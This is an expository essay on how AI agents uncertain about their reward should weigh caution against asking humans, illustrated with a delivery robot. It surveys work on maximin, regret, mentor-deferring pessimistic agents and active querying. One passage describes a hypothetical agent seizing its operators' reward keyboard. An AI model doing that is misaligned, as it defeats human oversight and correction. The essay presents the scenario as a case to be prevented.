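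Their solution is a more permissive rule, which rejects an option only if another option is better according to every member. They prove that this rule always allows learning free evidence, though it may also allow avoiding it, and they argue that no plausible rule for sets of probabilities does better. If the delivery robot treats R1 and R2 as two members, the rule excludes waiting, because the road scores higher under both, but permits the road, the track and the garden. A designer would need to add something to the rule to keep the robot off the lawn, or to ensure that it asks questions rather than merely allowing it to.

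The trouble doesn't arise with every set of probabilities. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) describes a class of problems in which more informative experiments are still worth more to an agent that plans for the worst average, and proves this by rewriting those problems as ordinary Bayesian ones.

The dispute over rationality matters less for robots than for people. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's point that a decision model can be changed applies directly to a robot's designers, who can choose its decision rule and presumably want one under which it doesn't leave addresses unread.

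### Gamblers who distrust the odds

So far the robot has had to learn by asking. In a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, an agent can learn by trying, because each pull of an unfamiliar machine gives a reward and also shows how good the machine is. The delivery robot can't learn this way because the garden gives it no reward it can observe, but bandits show how pessimism affects learning in agents that can.

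Suppose a familiar machine gives 4 points a pull, a new one gives either 10 every time or 0 every time, and the player has 20 pulls. Compared with staying on the familiar machine, trying the new one once loses 4 points if it is bad and gains 120 over the 20 pulls if it is good. A player who maximizes the average total should try it if the chance that it is good is above about 3.2%. A player who holds a range of probabilities and goes by the lowest tries it only if the lowest is above about 3.2%. If the range runs from half the best guess to twice the best guess, the best guess has to reach about 6.5%. When the best guess is between 3.2% and 6.5%, this cautious player never pulls the new machine and so never finds out whether it is good.

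In *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem*, Pourbabaee (2021) proves a result of this kind for a player who is certain about one machine and has ambiguous beliefs about the other. The player imagines an opponent, "nature", who is penalized for distorting the odds against the player, much like the opponent in *A Unifying Lens*. The best strategy is to try the ambiguous machine only while the belief that it is good stays above a threshold, and the threshold rises with aversion to ambiguity.

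Pourbabaee then adds a second, unambiguous source of information about the ambiguous machine. This raises the threshold further, plausibly because a player with a reliable adviser has less need to learn by gambling. A higher threshold seems like the right direction for a robot that could do damage by experimenting, provided the robot consults the adviser.

### Using regret to price the question

Designers can replace maximin with minimax regret. A complete answer removes all regret, so it is worth the largest regret the agent would otherwise face. That value is positive unless one action is best under every candidate reward, in which case the agent gains nothing by asking. Partial answers can't hurt. An action's regret under one candidate doesn't depend on the others, so ruling some out can't raise the largest regret.

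The difference is clearest with the hostile candidate that gives −100 for every trip. Both rules keep the robot at the depot, but the robot that uses regret has a regret of 14 there if R1 is right, so it would give up as many as 14 points to find out. Regan and Boutilier's agent applied the same principle when it used regret to choose its yes-or-no questions.

This rule makes the robot ask too much. If R2 had a probability of one in a million, a robot that maximizes the average would drive through the garden and give up at most 0.000024 points for the answer. A robot using minimax regret would still give up 4, because it would otherwise take the track. The answer would raise its average score by about 4 points, but driving through the garden without asking would achieve almost all of that gain. If its designers let it choose at random, it would give up 3.84 points, the most that a robot maximizing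 the average would give up under any odds (reached when R2 has a probability of 0.16). A robot using minimax regret therefore values questions as if the odds were whatever makes them most worth asking. With a long list of far-fetched candidates, it could take up a great deal of its designers' time.

### One rule for acting and another for asking

Alternatively, the robot can keep maximin for choosing routes and use the average for choosing questions. It would stay on the road until it had an answer, but it would ask whenever the penalty for asking was less than the average gain, which is 9.0 points at nine-to-one odds.

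The asking rule depends on probabilities that the robot can only guess, but the guess matters much less here than in choosing a route. If *q* is the probability of R2, the average gain from an answer is 10 − 10*q*, so a question with a 2-point penalty is worth asking for any *q* below 0.8. A bad guess is also less harmful, since it can lead to an unnecessary question or a missed one, whereas the same guess used to choose a route can ruin a garden. For a robot whose designers can't supply good odds, asking seems the best available repair.

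Liampas's robot already keeps its questions separate from its cautious planning. It asks a fixed number in each new environment, regardless of how much its planner values the answers. But this separation has to cover everything that asking requires. If the robot must drive back to the depot to ask, a maximin planner will reject the detour, which is sure to lower the reward and gains nothing in the worst case.

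Using separate rules for asking and acting is safe when the robot is cautious over a plain list of candidates, but it can backfire when the robot is cautious over a set of probabilities. In the marble game, an asking rule that averaged over the possible divisions would accept the news about the urn, and the acting rule would then turn down a bet worth 1 point. Designers would have to check that the acting rule makes good use of the information gained by asking.

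### Keeping options open until the answer comes

Often nobody can answer before the robot has to set out, but it can still choose a first step that leaves the good routes available. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) argues for this with the example of a robot that has to bake a pie without knowing which filling the person wants. The robot can make the dough, which every pie needs, and leave the filling until the person is there to tell it.

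Their framework is the *assistance game*, in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function that the assistant is initially unsure about. *AssistanceZero* (2025) contrasts this with autocomplete assistants such as Copilot, which predict the user's next action when they should complement it. In an assistance game, the person's later actions are evidence about the reward, and a good assistant plans for that evidence before it arrives.

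Suppose the designer will reply at ten o'clock and the robot has to leave at half past nine. It can drive to a junction from which it can still reach both the road and the garden, which lowers its score by 1 point. It then scores 13 if the reply is R1 and 3 if the reply is R2. The average is 12.0, compared with 10.6 for driving through the garden straight away, so a robot that maximizes the average goes to the junction and waits. It avoids the garden until the reply comes, without any worst-case rule. Ramachandran and Amir's proof doesn't apply here, because the robot expects new evidence about the reward.

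Planning ahead corrects the timing of the robot's decision, but not the probabilities behind it. Going to the junction is worth giving up 1 point only if the probability of R2 is above 1/24, or about 4%. A robot that preferred simple rules strongly enough to give R2 a probability of 1% would drive straight through the garden, even with the reply half an hour away.

It doesn't help maximin either. The maximin robot's worst case is 3 if it goes to the junction and 4 if it takes the road, so it takes the road at half past nine, and the ten o'clock reply doesn't affect that trip. Minimax regret works better. A robot using it has a largest regret of 1 if it goes to the junction, compared with 4 if it takes the track, and it would go to the junction whatever the odds.

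Computing such plans is hard because the assistant has to reason about everything the person might do and what each action would reveal. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues present what they describe as the first provably efficient algorithms for repeated assistance games. Their assistant sees only the person's actions, while the person also observes a hidden state of the world. They measure performance by *assistance regret*, the gap between the total reward the pair collected and what the best joint policies would have collected in hindsight. This measures how fast an assistant learns to be useful, but a robot that drove through one garden could still score well over thousands of trips.

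## Can asking a person bring the conservatism to an end?

An agent can be cautious about acting yet willing to ask if its designers give it a separate rule for each. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define such an agent mathematically. It plans for the worst case, but it can hand any decision to a *mentor*, a person or trusted policy that chooses the action. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor while asking less and less, and that with high probability it never causes a new kind of event on its own.

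The agent in these proofs observes a reward after every action. The delivery robot doesn't, and that turns out to matter a great deal.

### The pessimistic agent

The agent's hypotheses are *world-models*. Each one predicts what the agent will see and what reward it will get after any sequence of actions, so every world-model includes a candidate reward. The list of models can be infinite. A model's predictions can depend on everything that has happened so far, and a model can contain traps the agent could never escape. The agent initially gives each model some positive probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule.

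To choose an action, the agent goes through the models from most to least probable until they cover more than a share β of its belief, and ignores the rest. It then picks the policy whose worst expected reward across the models it kept is highest. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Suppose the delivery robot has three models:

| World-model | Probability | Reward for the road | Reward for the garden |
|---|---|---|---|
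| A | 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0 |

With β at 0.95, models A and B are enough, so the robot ignores C and drives through the garden, where its worst case is 0.8. With β at 0.99, it also has to consider C, so it takes the road.

The agent decides whether to ask by comparing its own worst-case value with a sampled estimate of the mentor's value, rather than with the mentor's worst case. It draws one world-model at random, according to the probabilities it assigns them. It also draws a *mentor-model*, which is a guess about how the mentor behaves, and calculates how much reward that mentor would collect in that world. If that reward exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, the agent defers to the mentor. It also defers if its worst-case value is zero whatever it does.

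Say β is 0.99, the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the robot thinks the mentor is equally likely to prefer the garden or the road. If the robot draws model A and a mentor who likes the garden, the mentor's result is 0.5 better than the robot's, and the random amount falls below 0.5 a quarter of the time. Over all possible draws, the robot asks on about 12% of trips.

If the mentor then drives through the garden and the reward is 0.9, model C was wrong, and the robot starts using gardens itself. If the mentor keeps to the road every time, the robot comes to expect that, so it has nothing to gain from asking and stays on the road too. A robot using plain maximin would not have asked, because the answer can't improve its worst case.

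### Why it catches up with its mentor

The first result is that, with probability 1, the agent's value in the long run is no lower than the mentor's. The proof is by contradiction.

Suppose the mentor's policy stayed better than the agent's by some fixed amount, however long the agent ran. The agent's lists include the true world-model and the mentor's real policy, and Bayes' rule almost surely never drives their probabilities down to zero. The agent would therefore keep drawing that pair, and keep asking, with a probability that doesn't shrink, so it would see the mentor's policy in action again and again. Cohen and Hutter prove that the models the agent keeps come to agree with the truth about whatever it goes on observing, so its worst-case estimate of copying the mentor for the next few steps would become accurate. The agent picks the policy with the best worst case, so it would copy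 the mentor if that were better over those steps. The mentor's advantage would have to lie further ahead. Repeating the argument pushes the advantage further still, until the discount on later rewards makes it smaller than the fixed amount, which contradicts the assumption.

The second result, that the probability of asking goes to zero, follows from the first. The agent asks only when a sampled mentor looks better than the agent's own worst case by a positive margin, and that gap closes.

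Neither result gives a time by which the questions will stop, though, and the probability of asking can go to zero without any limit on the number of questions. If the chance of asking at the *t*th decision were 1/√*t*, the agent would ask about 2,000 times in its first million decisions and 20,000 times in its first hundred million. Cohen and Hutter explain that a bound on total losses is impossible in worlds as general as theirs, because a trap can make one mistake permanent. They mention a stronger result for a narrower case, in which Kosoy (2019) bounded the losses of an agent in a world that may contain traps, given an expert mentor and a finite list of models that includes the true one. Li and colleagues also relied on a short list of hypotheses to limit the questions from their learners, which may reply "I don't know".

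The agent can do better than its mentor. In one toy case, the mentor flips a fair coin at every step, and the reward is 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails. Whatever β is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter give this as a reason to prefer their agent to one that simply imitates the mentor. They also expect a 99% pessimistic agent to notice patterns that people miss but that the evidence makes 99% likely to be real. This argument is informal, and the theorem only covers matching the mentor.

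### Why it seldom does anything first

The third result concerns events that have never happened before, such as a robot driving into a river. For any such event E, there is a possible twin of the true world that behaves identically until E happens, after which every reward is zero forever. No evidence from before E can change the odds between the two worlds. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps the twin among its models, so any plan that causes E has a worst case of zero. The agent then chooses another plan, or defers to the mentor if every plan has a worst case of zero.

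Let *w* be the probability the agent gives the true world at the start, and *c* the probability of the twin divided by that of the true world. Then

P(the agent is never the first to cause E) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (*c* × *w*)

The mentor may still cause E. If people trust the mentor not to, it will probably never happen.

The designers need only an upper limit on how much computing it takes to check whether E has happened, so that they can include all world-models of that complexity. Nobody has to describe E or even think of it, whereas in inverse reward design someone has to put a weight for lava into the prior. Having the mentor act instead of watching and stepping in also helps, because a person might not recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster but might still be very unlikely to carry it out.

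### How high to set β

Suppose the true world starts with a probability of 0.01 and the twin is a thousand times less probable. For a 99% chance that the agent is never the first to cause E, β has to be at least 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act alone for a while lowers the required β, because the true world gains probability. If that probability reaches 0.5, a β of 0.999995 is enough.

Such a β covers much more than rivers. A twin in which rewards stop after the first delivery in snow is about as simple to describe as one in which they stop after the first drive into a river, so an agent that takes the river twin seriously will also take the snow twin seriously. Almost everything a working robot does is new under some simple description. If a trip has 20 yes-or-no features, such as snow, darkness and a fragile parcel, there are more than a million combinations, and each will be new to the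 robot at some point.

Cohen has written that it isn't clear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident of its safety. A more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it begins to act, and in the extreme it would hand every decision to the mentor. By the second theorem, the questions eventually become rare for any β below 1, but that could take longer than anyone will run the robot.

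The trade-off seems unavoidable for a method with no information about which events are bad. The theorem protects against every simple new event equally, and most new events are harmless. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their own agent has not been tested this way because computing it is practical only when the list of models is very simple.

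### When no reward arrives

Even observed rewards can be ambiguous. Cohen and Hutter imagine an agent whose operators type its rewards at a keyboard. Under one world-model, the reward depends on how satisfied the operators are. Under another, it is whatever number someone enters, so the best plan is to seize the keyboard. Both models fit all the observations so far. An agent that maximizes its average reward across the models might try seizing the keyboard to find out which is right. For the pessimistic agent, if it keeps both models, seizing the keyboard has a poor worst case because it would leave the operators dissatisfied. Cohen and Hutter present this as a plausible argument but warn against relying on it.

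In that example, the rewards keep arriving, but the delivery robot gets none. What it sees on a trip is the same whether a path means any surface it can drive on (R1) or only those it has permission to use (R2), so the mentor can take control a thousand times without changing the relative odds of R1 and R2. The proof that the agent matches its mentor requires the agent's models to converge on the truth about rewards, which doesn't happen here.

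The agent is still protected against new events, but in a way nobody would want, because a single new event can make it defer to the mentor forever. Suppose the mentor drives through a garden, which has never happened before. If the agent observed rewards, the next positive reward would rule out the twin world in which rewards have stopped. Without observed rewards, the twin world stays as probable as before, and every future action in it is worth zero. The agent's worst case is therefore zero whatever it does, so it lets the mentor drive on that trip and every later one.

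The mentor's choices could substitute for the missing rewards, but Cohen and Hutter's agent can't use them that way because it keeps its beliefs about the mentor separate from its beliefs about the world. If the mentor avoids a garden, the agent updates its beliefs about the mentor but not about gardens. Designers could connect the two sets of beliefs by assuming that the mentor tends to pick routes that score well under the intended reward. Inverse reward design makes a similar assumption about reward designers.

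Suppose the probability that the mentor takes a route is proportional to exp(0.1 × its score), using the four scores in the original delivery table. A mentor who follows R1 then takes the road 16% of the time, and one who follows R2 takes it 40% of the time. Each trip by road multiplies the odds on R2 by about 2.5, so five such trips raise the probability of R2 from 0.1 to 0.91. The robot must still be right about which routes the mentor could have taken, because the five trips would be no evidence for R2 if the garden gate was locked.

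### Choosing the question

Waiting for a mentor to come across a case that helps identify the intended reward function is slow. A robot that can ask its designers questions can choose ones whose answers would distinguish between its candidate reward functions.

In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, the designer answers a series of questions, each a choice between a few reward functions. For example, a program buys flights for Alice, who would pay $5 extra to avoid a layover and $3 extra to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts her proxy reward until the program picks the best flight in training, a $7 nonstop. The program never wrongly picks an overnight flight in training, so she forgets to penalize overnight flights, and it later buys her one.

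Her final proxy shows which training flight she likes best, but not how she would rank two worse flights. So the program asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would lead it to buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would lead it to buy an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, so the program learns that she would pay more than $2 to avoid flying overnight. With five reward functions, there are five possibilities for which is best but 120 possible rankings, and comparing the functions in pairs can reveal the whole ranking.

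The program asks the question with the greatest *expected information gain*:

(uncertainty about the answer) − (average uncertainty about the answer if the reward were known)

The gain is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. At nine-to-one odds, a reliable answer to "R1 or R2?" gives a gain of about 0.47 bits. If the person would answer by tossing a coin, whatever the company meant, both terms are one bit and the gain is zero. The measure does not include reward. A question about whether the company prefers red parcels to blue ones could have a higher gain than one about gardens, even if the robot never chooses a parcel.

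A simulated Alice answered 20 questions in each experiment. In one task the agent chose among 100 flights with 20 features each, and in the other it moved around a 10 × 10 grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. After as few as five questions, asking her to choose from a few options, even randomly selected ones, led to less regret in new environments than asking for the best reward function overall. Questions with more options did better at first, since they quickly identified the best behavior in training. Choosing questions for their information gain reduced regret further. The agent then planned with the average reward under its beliefs, so the experiments don't include cautious behavior.

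Like the original method, the questions are limited to behavior in one training environment, so Alice could answer all 20 about Rob's maps of dirt and grass without changing the probabilities Rob assigns to lava's possible rewards.

Liampas dealt with this by asking about the environments the robot meets in use. The robot plans cautiously, stores these environments until it has a batch, and then asks which of several reward functions works best in each. The simulated person answered separately for every environment. When Liampas tried one answer for a whole batch, the robot's beliefs never settled on a single reward.

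With questions about a single environment, the robot came close to the best performance after about 50 answers but never identified the true reward. With batches of five environments and five questions each, it identified the true reward after 30 answers, and with batches of ten, after only 10. The robot lost a lot of reward while it was unsure, because it kept to very safe routes. This loss disappeared abruptly at about the time the robot became nearly certain of the true reward, so asking did end the conservatism, at least in this case.

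When each new batch also introduced new features, about 40 answers were enough. But the robot had a weight for every feature from the beginning, and the new features had just read zero until then, like a lava detector that had never gone off. The correct reward was also always among the candidates it considered.

A robot also has to know when to stop asking. Regan and Boutilier point out that a robot can choose its questions without calculating its minimax regret, simply by asking about the reward with the widest remaining range and cutting that range in half. It needs the calculation only to check whether the regret is low enough to stop, which it could do after every few questions. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown et al., 2018) uses a similar test for robots that learn from demonstrations. The robot asks about situations where it could do very badly, and has a way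 to tell when it has seen enough to perform the task safely.

### Asking for permission

Often the robot only needs to know whether it may do one particular thing, not the whole reward. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), give the example of an office robot that has to turn off a switch. The quickest path would dirty a clean carpet. Other paths require moving a box, which might hold something fragile, or opening a door. The person hasn't said whether the robot may do any of these things.

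The robot sorts the features of the office into those it may change, those it mustn't, and those it isn't sure it may change, and it treats the uncertain ones as forbidden. This makes it a conservative agent whose candidates are all the possible sets of permissions, so ten uncertain features give 1,024 candidates. The robot then asks about some of the uncertain features to find a better plan.

Asking about every feature would annoy anyone. The robot first works out which features could matter. A feature could matter if the robot's best plan would change it under some combination of answers. In the office, these features are the carpet, two boxes and one door. A third box and another door are never in the way, so the robot never asks about them.

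If the robot may interrupt the person only once, to ask about *k* features, it chooses them by minimax regret. For each possible question, it finds the most benefit it could miss by not asking about a different set of *k* features, and it picks the question for which this is smallest. This rule is milder than the strictest rule, by which the robot still chooses its actions, and neither rule requires probabilities.

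Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithm in 1,500 trials on a 6 × 6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets. The robot didn't know which carpets it could walk on. The easier route crossed carpets, but one path along the edges was always free of them. The algorithm always found a minimax-regret question, as exhaustive search did, but in much less time. A simpler greedy method was about as good when the robot could ask about only a few features or when few were relevant. The greedy method did worst by comparison when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant features.

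This robot always had an acceptable plan to fall back on, but the one in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) starts without one. It asks a person about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or can show that none exists. If none exists, it tells the person.

In delivery terms, their small example is a house that the robot can reach by two routes. Both go through a private gate, then one crosses a lawn and the other a courtyard. The chance of permission is 0.5 for the gate and 0.6 each for the lawn and the courtyard. A robot that starts with the most likely permission asks about the lawn first and needs 2.24 questions on average. One that starts with the gate needs 1.7, because half the time the answer is no and there is nothing left to ask. The number of possible orders grows so fast with the number of features that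 finding the best one is impractical, so Zhang and colleagues use an approximation that they found to be nearly as good.

Asking about features works only if the robot already represents the right ones. For example, it has to represent "lawn" as a separate feature before it can ask whether lawns are allowed.

### Asking about things that have not happened

All these robots ask about situations they have met or can already describe. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019), the agent instead makes up situations and asks a person to judge them, so it can learn about a trap without falling into it.

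They illustrate this with a runaway train that can be diverted to another track. In ordinary training cases, one track is empty or the train is already on the one with fewer people. Someone who only counts deaths and someone who objects to causing any would give the same verdicts in these cases, so the agent can't tell which reward is meant. The agent should ask about a case where the train is heading for many people and a few are on the other track. The two would disagree there, but such a case might never come up in training.

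The method, called ReQueST, has three steps. First, the agent collects experience and uses it to train a model of how its world works. In these experiments, it collects the experience by moving at random. Second, it uses the model to construct short imagined episodes, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Neural networks learn to predict the labels, the agent constructs new episodes, and the cycle repeats. Third, the agent plans with the reward it has learned.

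The imagined episodes are of four kinds:

- Episodes on which an ensemble of reward networks disagrees most.
- Episodes with the highest predicted reward, which catch mistakes that the agent would exploit.
- Episodes with the lowest predicted reward, which provide examples of unsafe behavior.
- Episodes as different as possible from earlier ones.

In a navigation experiment, the agent started near its goal during training and beside a trap in the far corner during testing. Agents that could ask only about places they visited in training never learned about any unsafe positions, and they failed 75% of the time. The ReQueST agent correctly classified every unsafe position and never entered the trap, although it had visited no positions while learning the reward.

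How realistic the imagined episodes should be depends on the task. A setting controls how realistic they must be according to the agent's model. In the navigation test, a low setting was essential because realistic episodes would have stayed near the goal. In a car-racing game, where people could hardly interpret an unrealistic picture of a road, the most realistic episodes worked best.

The method would probably do worse in practice than these numbers suggest. The users were simulated and always labeled correctly. In the navigation test, a position was just a pair of coordinates, so the agent could easily imagine being in the trap. It would have more trouble imagining a garden it had never seen. In a task with handwritten digits, the training environment showed only 5 to 9 and the test only 0 to 4. But the model that generated the pictures had trained on all ten digits, so the agent could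 generate pictures of the test digits and ask about them. Reddy and colleagues also acknowledge that the agent may enter unsafe places while it gathers experience for its model. They suggest reusing that model for many later tasks, or training it on safe demonstrations and records of past failures.

For the delivery robot, though, this is close to what the company needs. Someone in an office could mark a simulated picture of the robot halfway across a lawn as unsafe, without the robot damaging a real lawn. The person could also check the behavior the robot now predicts to be best and worst, and stop answering once both look right.

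### How many answers are enough?

If the person can be wrong, no answer rules out a candidate completely, so a maximin robot would stay on the road forever. Cohen and Hutter's β can avoid this, because the robot drops a candidate once the others make up a large enough share of its belief.

Suppose the company meant R1, the robot starts with nine-to-one odds in favor of R1, and the person it asks answers correctly nine times out of ten. Each "R1" answer then divides the robot's odds on R2 by nine.

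| β | "R1" answers needed before the robot drops R2 |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 3 |
| 0.9999999 | 7 |

When the list has only two candidates, extreme pessimism adds only a few questions. Cohen and Hutter's agent is in a much worse position, because it has to deal with every new kind of event its models can describe. This suggests that the effort should go into questions about a short list of well-chosen candidates.

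The seven answers have to be independent, however. Someone who thinks the question is about how soft the ground is will give the same wrong answer every time. If the one-in-ten chance of error comes from misunderstandings like that, the probability of R2 stays at about 1.2% however often the robot asks the same person. With β at 0.999, the robot would then have to ask somebody else or reword the question before it could drop R2. A robot that wrongly treats the repeated answers as independent would drop R2 after the third answer.

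## When should caution be relaxed, and what if no answer comes?

Suppose the robot asks the company about its shortcuts, and someone writes back "private tracks are fine". The reply fits R1, under which any drivable surface is a path. It also fits R2, because the company may have arranged this with the owners, which would give the robot permission. The track now scores 10 under both candidates, but the reply doesn't cover gardens.

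| Action | Under R1 | Under R2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Private track | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Garden | 14 | −20 | 30 |

A maximin robot moves from the road to the track. At nine-to-one odds, a robot that maximizes the average still drives through the garden, because that route averages 10.6 points against 10. If the designers took the reply as the end of the ambiguity and switched the robot from maximin to maximizing the average, it would drive through the garden.

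### Rules for stopping

One rule is to end the caution when all the remaining candidates agree on the best action, even if they disagree about everything else. On a route with a road and a track but no garden, R1 and R2 both favor the track, so the robot can take it without asking further. On a route with a garden, they disagree on the best action, so the robot stays cautious. But a single far-fetched candidate that prefers waiting can stop the rule from ever applying.

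A looser rule ends the caution when the largest regret of the best compromise falls below a set bound. The track's largest regret was 4 both before and after the reply, so a bound of 5 would have ended the caution before anyone answered, and a bound of 3 would keep it going now. The bound should depend on how often the choice comes up. A regret of 4 points may not justify a question about a single trip, but at 100 trips a day it becomes 400 points a day.

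Armstrong has proposed another measure of disagreement, which amounts to the value of a full answer for a robot that maximizes the average. This value was 2.4 points before the reply. If the odds stay at nine to one, it is now 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 10 − 10.6 = 3.0. The partial answer made a full answer more valuable because a robot that learned R2 was right could now use the track instead of the road.

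Under a third rule, a person grants permission for a class of cases, and the robot stops being cautious about that class only. If the person permits tracks, the robot can use them however its candidate reward functions score them, but gardens stay off limits until someone permits them too. The robot still has to interpret the class narrowly, since a track may run through a farmyard or end at a closed gate.

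This rule also stops the robot from reading too much into a permission. Suppose a company that meant R1 would always say tracks are fine, and a company that meant R2 would say so half the time. The reply then doubles the odds on R1 to 18 to 1. Similar replies about car parks and courtyards would raise the odds to 72 to 1. With each reply, a robot that maximizes the average would become more confident that the garden is fine, although nobody had mentioned gardens.

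### Learning to be less conservative

The robot could also become less cautious by watching what people normally do. Armstrong sketched a research project on this in *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so* (2021). The project starts from Victoria Krakovna's research on preventing side effects, which he criticizes for relying on formulas that keep an agent from moving the world too far from a baseline.

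Two of her test cases show what he thinks such formulas miss. In one, a conveyor belt carries a sushi roll that a person wants to eat, and the agent should leave it alone. In the other, the belt carries a vase that will smash, and the agent should take it off. An agent that then tried to return the world to its baseline would put the vase back on the belt. The agent should act differently in the two cases because people want to eat the sushi and don't want the vase to break, and distance from a baseline does not capture these preferences.

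Armstrong plans to simulate many such environments, some containing the agent and others containing simulated people or other programs. This world already runs acceptably without the agent, so the agent can learn what to preserve from what usually happens. He expects the agent to be far too conservative at first. For example, a robot surgeon that learned to preserve what usually happens might hurt its patients to keep their pain after surgery at the usual level. The next step would be to reduce the conservatism while keeping as much of the protection against side effects as possible. The post reports no results and does not explain how to carry out that step.

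A delivery robot that watched couriers use tracks and walk around lawns would get evidence about gardens without having to ask. But it would also see that robots never leave the road, and if it tried to preserve that pattern, it would never leave the road either.

### When there is nothing to find out

Some concepts have more than one good extension. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong gives the example of temperature, which began as the observation that today feels hot and yesterday felt cold. That idea led both to the physicist's definition in terms of energy and entropy and to the study of how heat feels to people. He thinks there is sometimes one clear extension, sometimes several, and sometimes a mixture.

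The choice matters more when the concept is part of a goal. Armstrong describes happiness as a bundle of features that usually occur together, such as smiling, feeling content and saying so. Suppose someone decides that people who can't form new memories aren't truly happy. This has little effect if the word is only a description, but an AI system whose goal is to increase happiness would then be free to sacrifice those people's happiness.

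He suggests first looking at why people value happiness, which favors the inner feeling over the smile, and then applying broader preferences such as consistency and respect for the individual. If several extensions remain equally good after that, he would permanently accept a conservative mix of them and stop trying to learn more. He suggests a smooth minimum as a first version of this mix. This function stays close to the lowest score but still responds to the others, as does the pessimistic formula with τ.

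A permanent mix needs a milder rule than temporary caution. Before the company's reply about tracks, a maximin robot on the road gave up an average of 5.1 points a trip compared with one on the track. At 100 trips a day, the loss is 510 points if the answer comes tomorrow and about 1.9 million if it takes ten years. Spending points on questions is also pointless when there is nothing to learn, so the robot first has to work out whether there is.

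It may be hard to tell when an ambiguity has been resolved, because people often answer questions they haven't settled. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a person who has to choose between two options she can't compare. She may pick at random and reverse her choice another day. They prove that she will then look irrational to a robot that assumes she can rank everything. They point out that people who compare a language model's answers during training usually face such forced choices.

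A robot can become sure of a preference that its manager doesn't have. Suppose the manager has no view on gardens and answers at random, while the robot assumes that each answer is right nine times in ten. Each answer again shifts the odds by a factor of nine. If the robot drops a candidate once the other has more than 99.9% of its belief, it drops R2 when the "R1" answers lead by three, and R1 when the "R2" answers lead by five. It drops one of them after 15 answers on average, and there is a five in eight chance that it ends up sure of R1 and starts driving through gardens. If the manager could say "I can't choose", the robot could settle on a permanent compromise instead.

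### When the true reward is not on the list

Suppose the company meant neither R1 nor R2, but wanted the robot to drive only on hard surfaces because wheels damage soft ground. The robot watches a driver cut across private courtyards without permission, and each such trip is twice as likely under R1 as under R2. After ten trips, the odds on R1 are more than 9,000 to one, and the robot drives over lawns. Nobody has told it anything false, but Bayes' rule only moves probability among the listed candidates, so the one that best fits the evidence can look almost certain even when all of them are wrong.

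Once only R1 is left, there is no disagreement, so neither a rule that waits for the candidates to agree nor a bound on regret offers any protection here. Permission for a class protects better, since a robot with permission to use courtyards would still have to ask about lawns.

Armstrong's *Immobile AI makes a move* shows how easily a list of candidate rewards can omit the intended one. An agent that can't move learns to use a laser to push black cubes to the bottom right of its view, where another agent collects them. Then it gains the ability to walk. It could return to its old position and carry on as before, or it could turn its head so that a cube appears at the bottom right of its view. Both fit the training rewards. Armstrong wants the agent to generate candidates like these and then ask its programmers, or satisfy as many candidates as it can. Going back to its old position satisfies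 both, so a cautious agent with only these two would gain nothing from being able to walk. The programmers probably want the cubes to reach the next agent, wherever it is.

A robot can look for signs that its list is incomplete. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, describe a person who pushes a robot arm down to keep a cup close to the table. If none of the robot's candidates includes distance from the table, it will take the push as evidence for some unrelated preference. Their robot also estimates how well each candidate explains the push, using the model

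P(push | candidate, β) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the push under that candidate)

As with Alice, β measures how competently the person seems to be pursuing the candidate. Most methods fix β in advance, but this robot infers it together with the candidate. If β is low for every candidate, the robot infers that none of them explains the push well and learns less from it. Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a seven-jointed arm, using demonstrations and physical corrections.

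The delivery robot could use the same check. A driver who crosses courtyards but goes around lawns fits neither R1, which favors the lawn, nor R2, which forbids the courtyard. But if the robot has seen only courtyards, R1 explains everything it has seen. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that a robot can mistake a missing candidate for slight noise in the person's behavior. A richer list of candidates makes this mistake more likely, because some candidate will explain almost any single action. The robot then needs much more varied input to discover that no candidate explains all of it.

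It is also unclear what an agent should do after detecting the problem. *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* discusses a detector for confusion in an AI modeled loosely on the brain. An alarm might mean the system's concepts are breaking down, or just that it has misunderstood something about proteins. The author is unsure of the next step, but suggests worrying mainly about confusion over safety-critical concepts, such as corrections from a supervisor. For a delivery robot, asking an open question ("what have I misunderstood about paths?") would probably be more useful than offering another choice between R1 and R2.

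### When the concepts keep splitting

Even after a correct answer, new ambiguities may arise. A robot that knows about tracks and gardens may next meet a frozen pond or a street closed for a market. If a new ambiguity comes up every ten days and the company takes two days to reply, the robot has an open question about a fifth of the time. With the same two-day wait, an agent that met a new ambiguity every hour would have about 48 questions open at once.

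Armstrong points out that an agent can also cause splits itself. For example, an AI police officer might learn to enforce the law while it has no influence over what the law is. Once it becomes powerful enough to change the law, "enforce the law" no longer has one clear meaning. He would want extra caution about such splits. An agent can also resolve a split. If it is rewarded both for happy citizens and for enforcing the law, it might work out that its programmers approve of both, and use their approval to judge cases where the two conflict.

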